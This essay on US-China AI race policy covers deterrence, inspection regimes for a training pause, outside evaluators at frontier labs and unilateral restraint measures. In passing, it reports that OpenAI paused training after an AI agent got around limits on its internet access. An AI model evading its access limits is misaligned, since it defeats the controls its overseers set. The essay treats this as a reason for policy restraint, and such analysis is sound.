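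Michael Mazarr doubts that the race will have a decisive winner. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. No single step would let one country dominate the other, so neither would have to strike first. He was responding to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and dangerous, because nobody knows what level of progress should trigger an attack.

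He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they cooperate against dangers such as AI-designed pathogens. The United States would monitor foreign AI progress closely and keep investing enough not to fall far behind. Above all, it would strengthen its power grids, computer networks and emergency services so that an attack or accident would do less damage.

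Mazarr's restraint therefore limits what a state does to its rival but leaves the state free to build more capable models. That makes it much easier to adopt than a pause, and resilience is worth having even if Beijing does nothing. But this restraint offers less protection if AI begins to improve itself quickly, which Amodei believes is starting to happen. A country could then gain a large lead, or lose control of a system, before the gradual adjustment Mazarr expects had time to work.

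### The case for inspectors

Proposals for a long pause rely on a formal agreement. In Plan A, part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. According to Gan, they pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited facilities, and they open their research to scrutiny.

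Five years is far longer than any pause in Gan's example. Growing computing power shrinks the response window, so a limit on new chips would help most directly. Plan A's inspectors could check such a limit, since they would already be counting chips.

Restricting chips solves only part of the problem, because training methods keep improving. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slowest rate, a developer could train it in the same time on about 400 chips after five years, and at the fastest, on fewer than 30 within two years. Inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than 30 chips, so Barnett would also restrict research that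 makes training more efficient.

He wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control its use. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few can run the finished model. The developer also could not prove that it had deleted every copy, since the weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

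Barnett concludes that almost any sustained restraint needs international verification, since a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. He accepts that leaders are unlikely to agree to intrusive inspections today, but notes that Washington and Moscow did so for nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because START I inspectors visited bases that held weapons, whereas inspectors checking a pause might need access to military data centres, intelligence agencies and commercial laboratories. There they could learn a great deal that is unrelated to compliance.

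His argument is strongest against long pauses. It does not rule out a short one, because a leader that stops for a few months can restart if its rival does not follow. It also does not apply to safety measures that leave the pace of development unchanged.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The first of Amodei's steps is such a measure. Anthropic committed to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company trains and protects its models as it claims, report incidents, and help assess both training methods and finished models.

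Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right" but offered no policy of his own. The exchange resembles the start of GRIT. Anthropic's example probably influenced OpenAI's decision, because OpenAI adopted the same measure. But Altman said slowing the frontier had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the company may already have been considering something similar.

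Amodei has described how such steps spread through recruiting. When people choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become interested in the practice too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this explanation in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, so it encourages its competitors to race as well as to copy its safety practices. The effect of recruiting is also likely to be weak between American and Chinese companies, which seldom compete for the same staff.

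The pledges are easier to document than the results. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) has a section on Anthropic's voluntary actions, but this is a company's account of its own conduct, which the evaluators are supposed to check. Better evidence would be a named team at each company, published terms of access and a report that the company could not edit. Without these, a company's competitors, let alone Beijing, cannot tell whether it has kept its word.

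Full access for evaluators would make a later slowdown easier to verify, because evaluators inside two companies could confirm that both had stopped a particular kind of training, but it would not slow development by itself. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A law could also stop a company from removing its evaluators, which the voluntary pledges cannot do.

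OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some training without making the pause conditional on the other's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses followed security failures and worries about what the models could do.

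It is not clear that any Chinese developer paused in response. Tencent and Moonshot came closest when they weakened their new models' hacking abilities, but Beijing's planned export controls explain that decision better than any action by OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What either side could begin alone

A government could take several of these measures without giving up its lead. The table shows what the government would lose from each measure if its rival did nothing in return, and what the rival could see.

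| Measure | Cost if the rival does nothing | What the rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research, with capability research unchanged | Computing power that companies could have sold to customers | Published results, but not the total effort |
| Outside evaluators in frontier companies | Some risk to trade secrets | The evaluators' public reports |
| Better protection against model theft | Money, and some inconvenience for researchers | Very little |
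| Keeping the weights of dangerous models private | Foreign users and outside improvements | Whether the weights appear online |
| A register of AI chips and their locations | Administrative work and some commercial privacy | Whatever the government publishes |
| Stronger infrastructure and emergency services | Public money | Much of the work |
| A promise not to attack the rival's AI programme | An option it would probably never use | Only the promise |

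Gan's figures favour the first measure. Raising safety's share of computing power to 25 per cent lowers the risk from 80 to 57 per cent without changing the leader's pace or lead. Better protection against theft would help by slowing diffusion. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion gives a leader that has stopped almost three more months before the follower catches up.

Measures that keep a rival behind are harder to present as restraint. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment because a concentrated industry is easier to monitor, while Amodei supports them to protect the American lead. Beijing is likely to focus mainly on Amodei's reason. A government that tightened chip controls while inviting China to slow down would come close to mixing conciliatory steps with threats, which Osgood warned against.

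The United States could also try a short pause. Under GRIT, Washington might announce that its leading companies would stop training more capable models for three months, continue their safety work, and restart on a fixed date. In Gan's example, this would use up a quarter of the time before the follower caught up. But China would have trouble confirming the pause, because the same data centres would still be serving customers, which looks much like training from outside. Washington would have to let someone Beijing trusted inspect the data centres.
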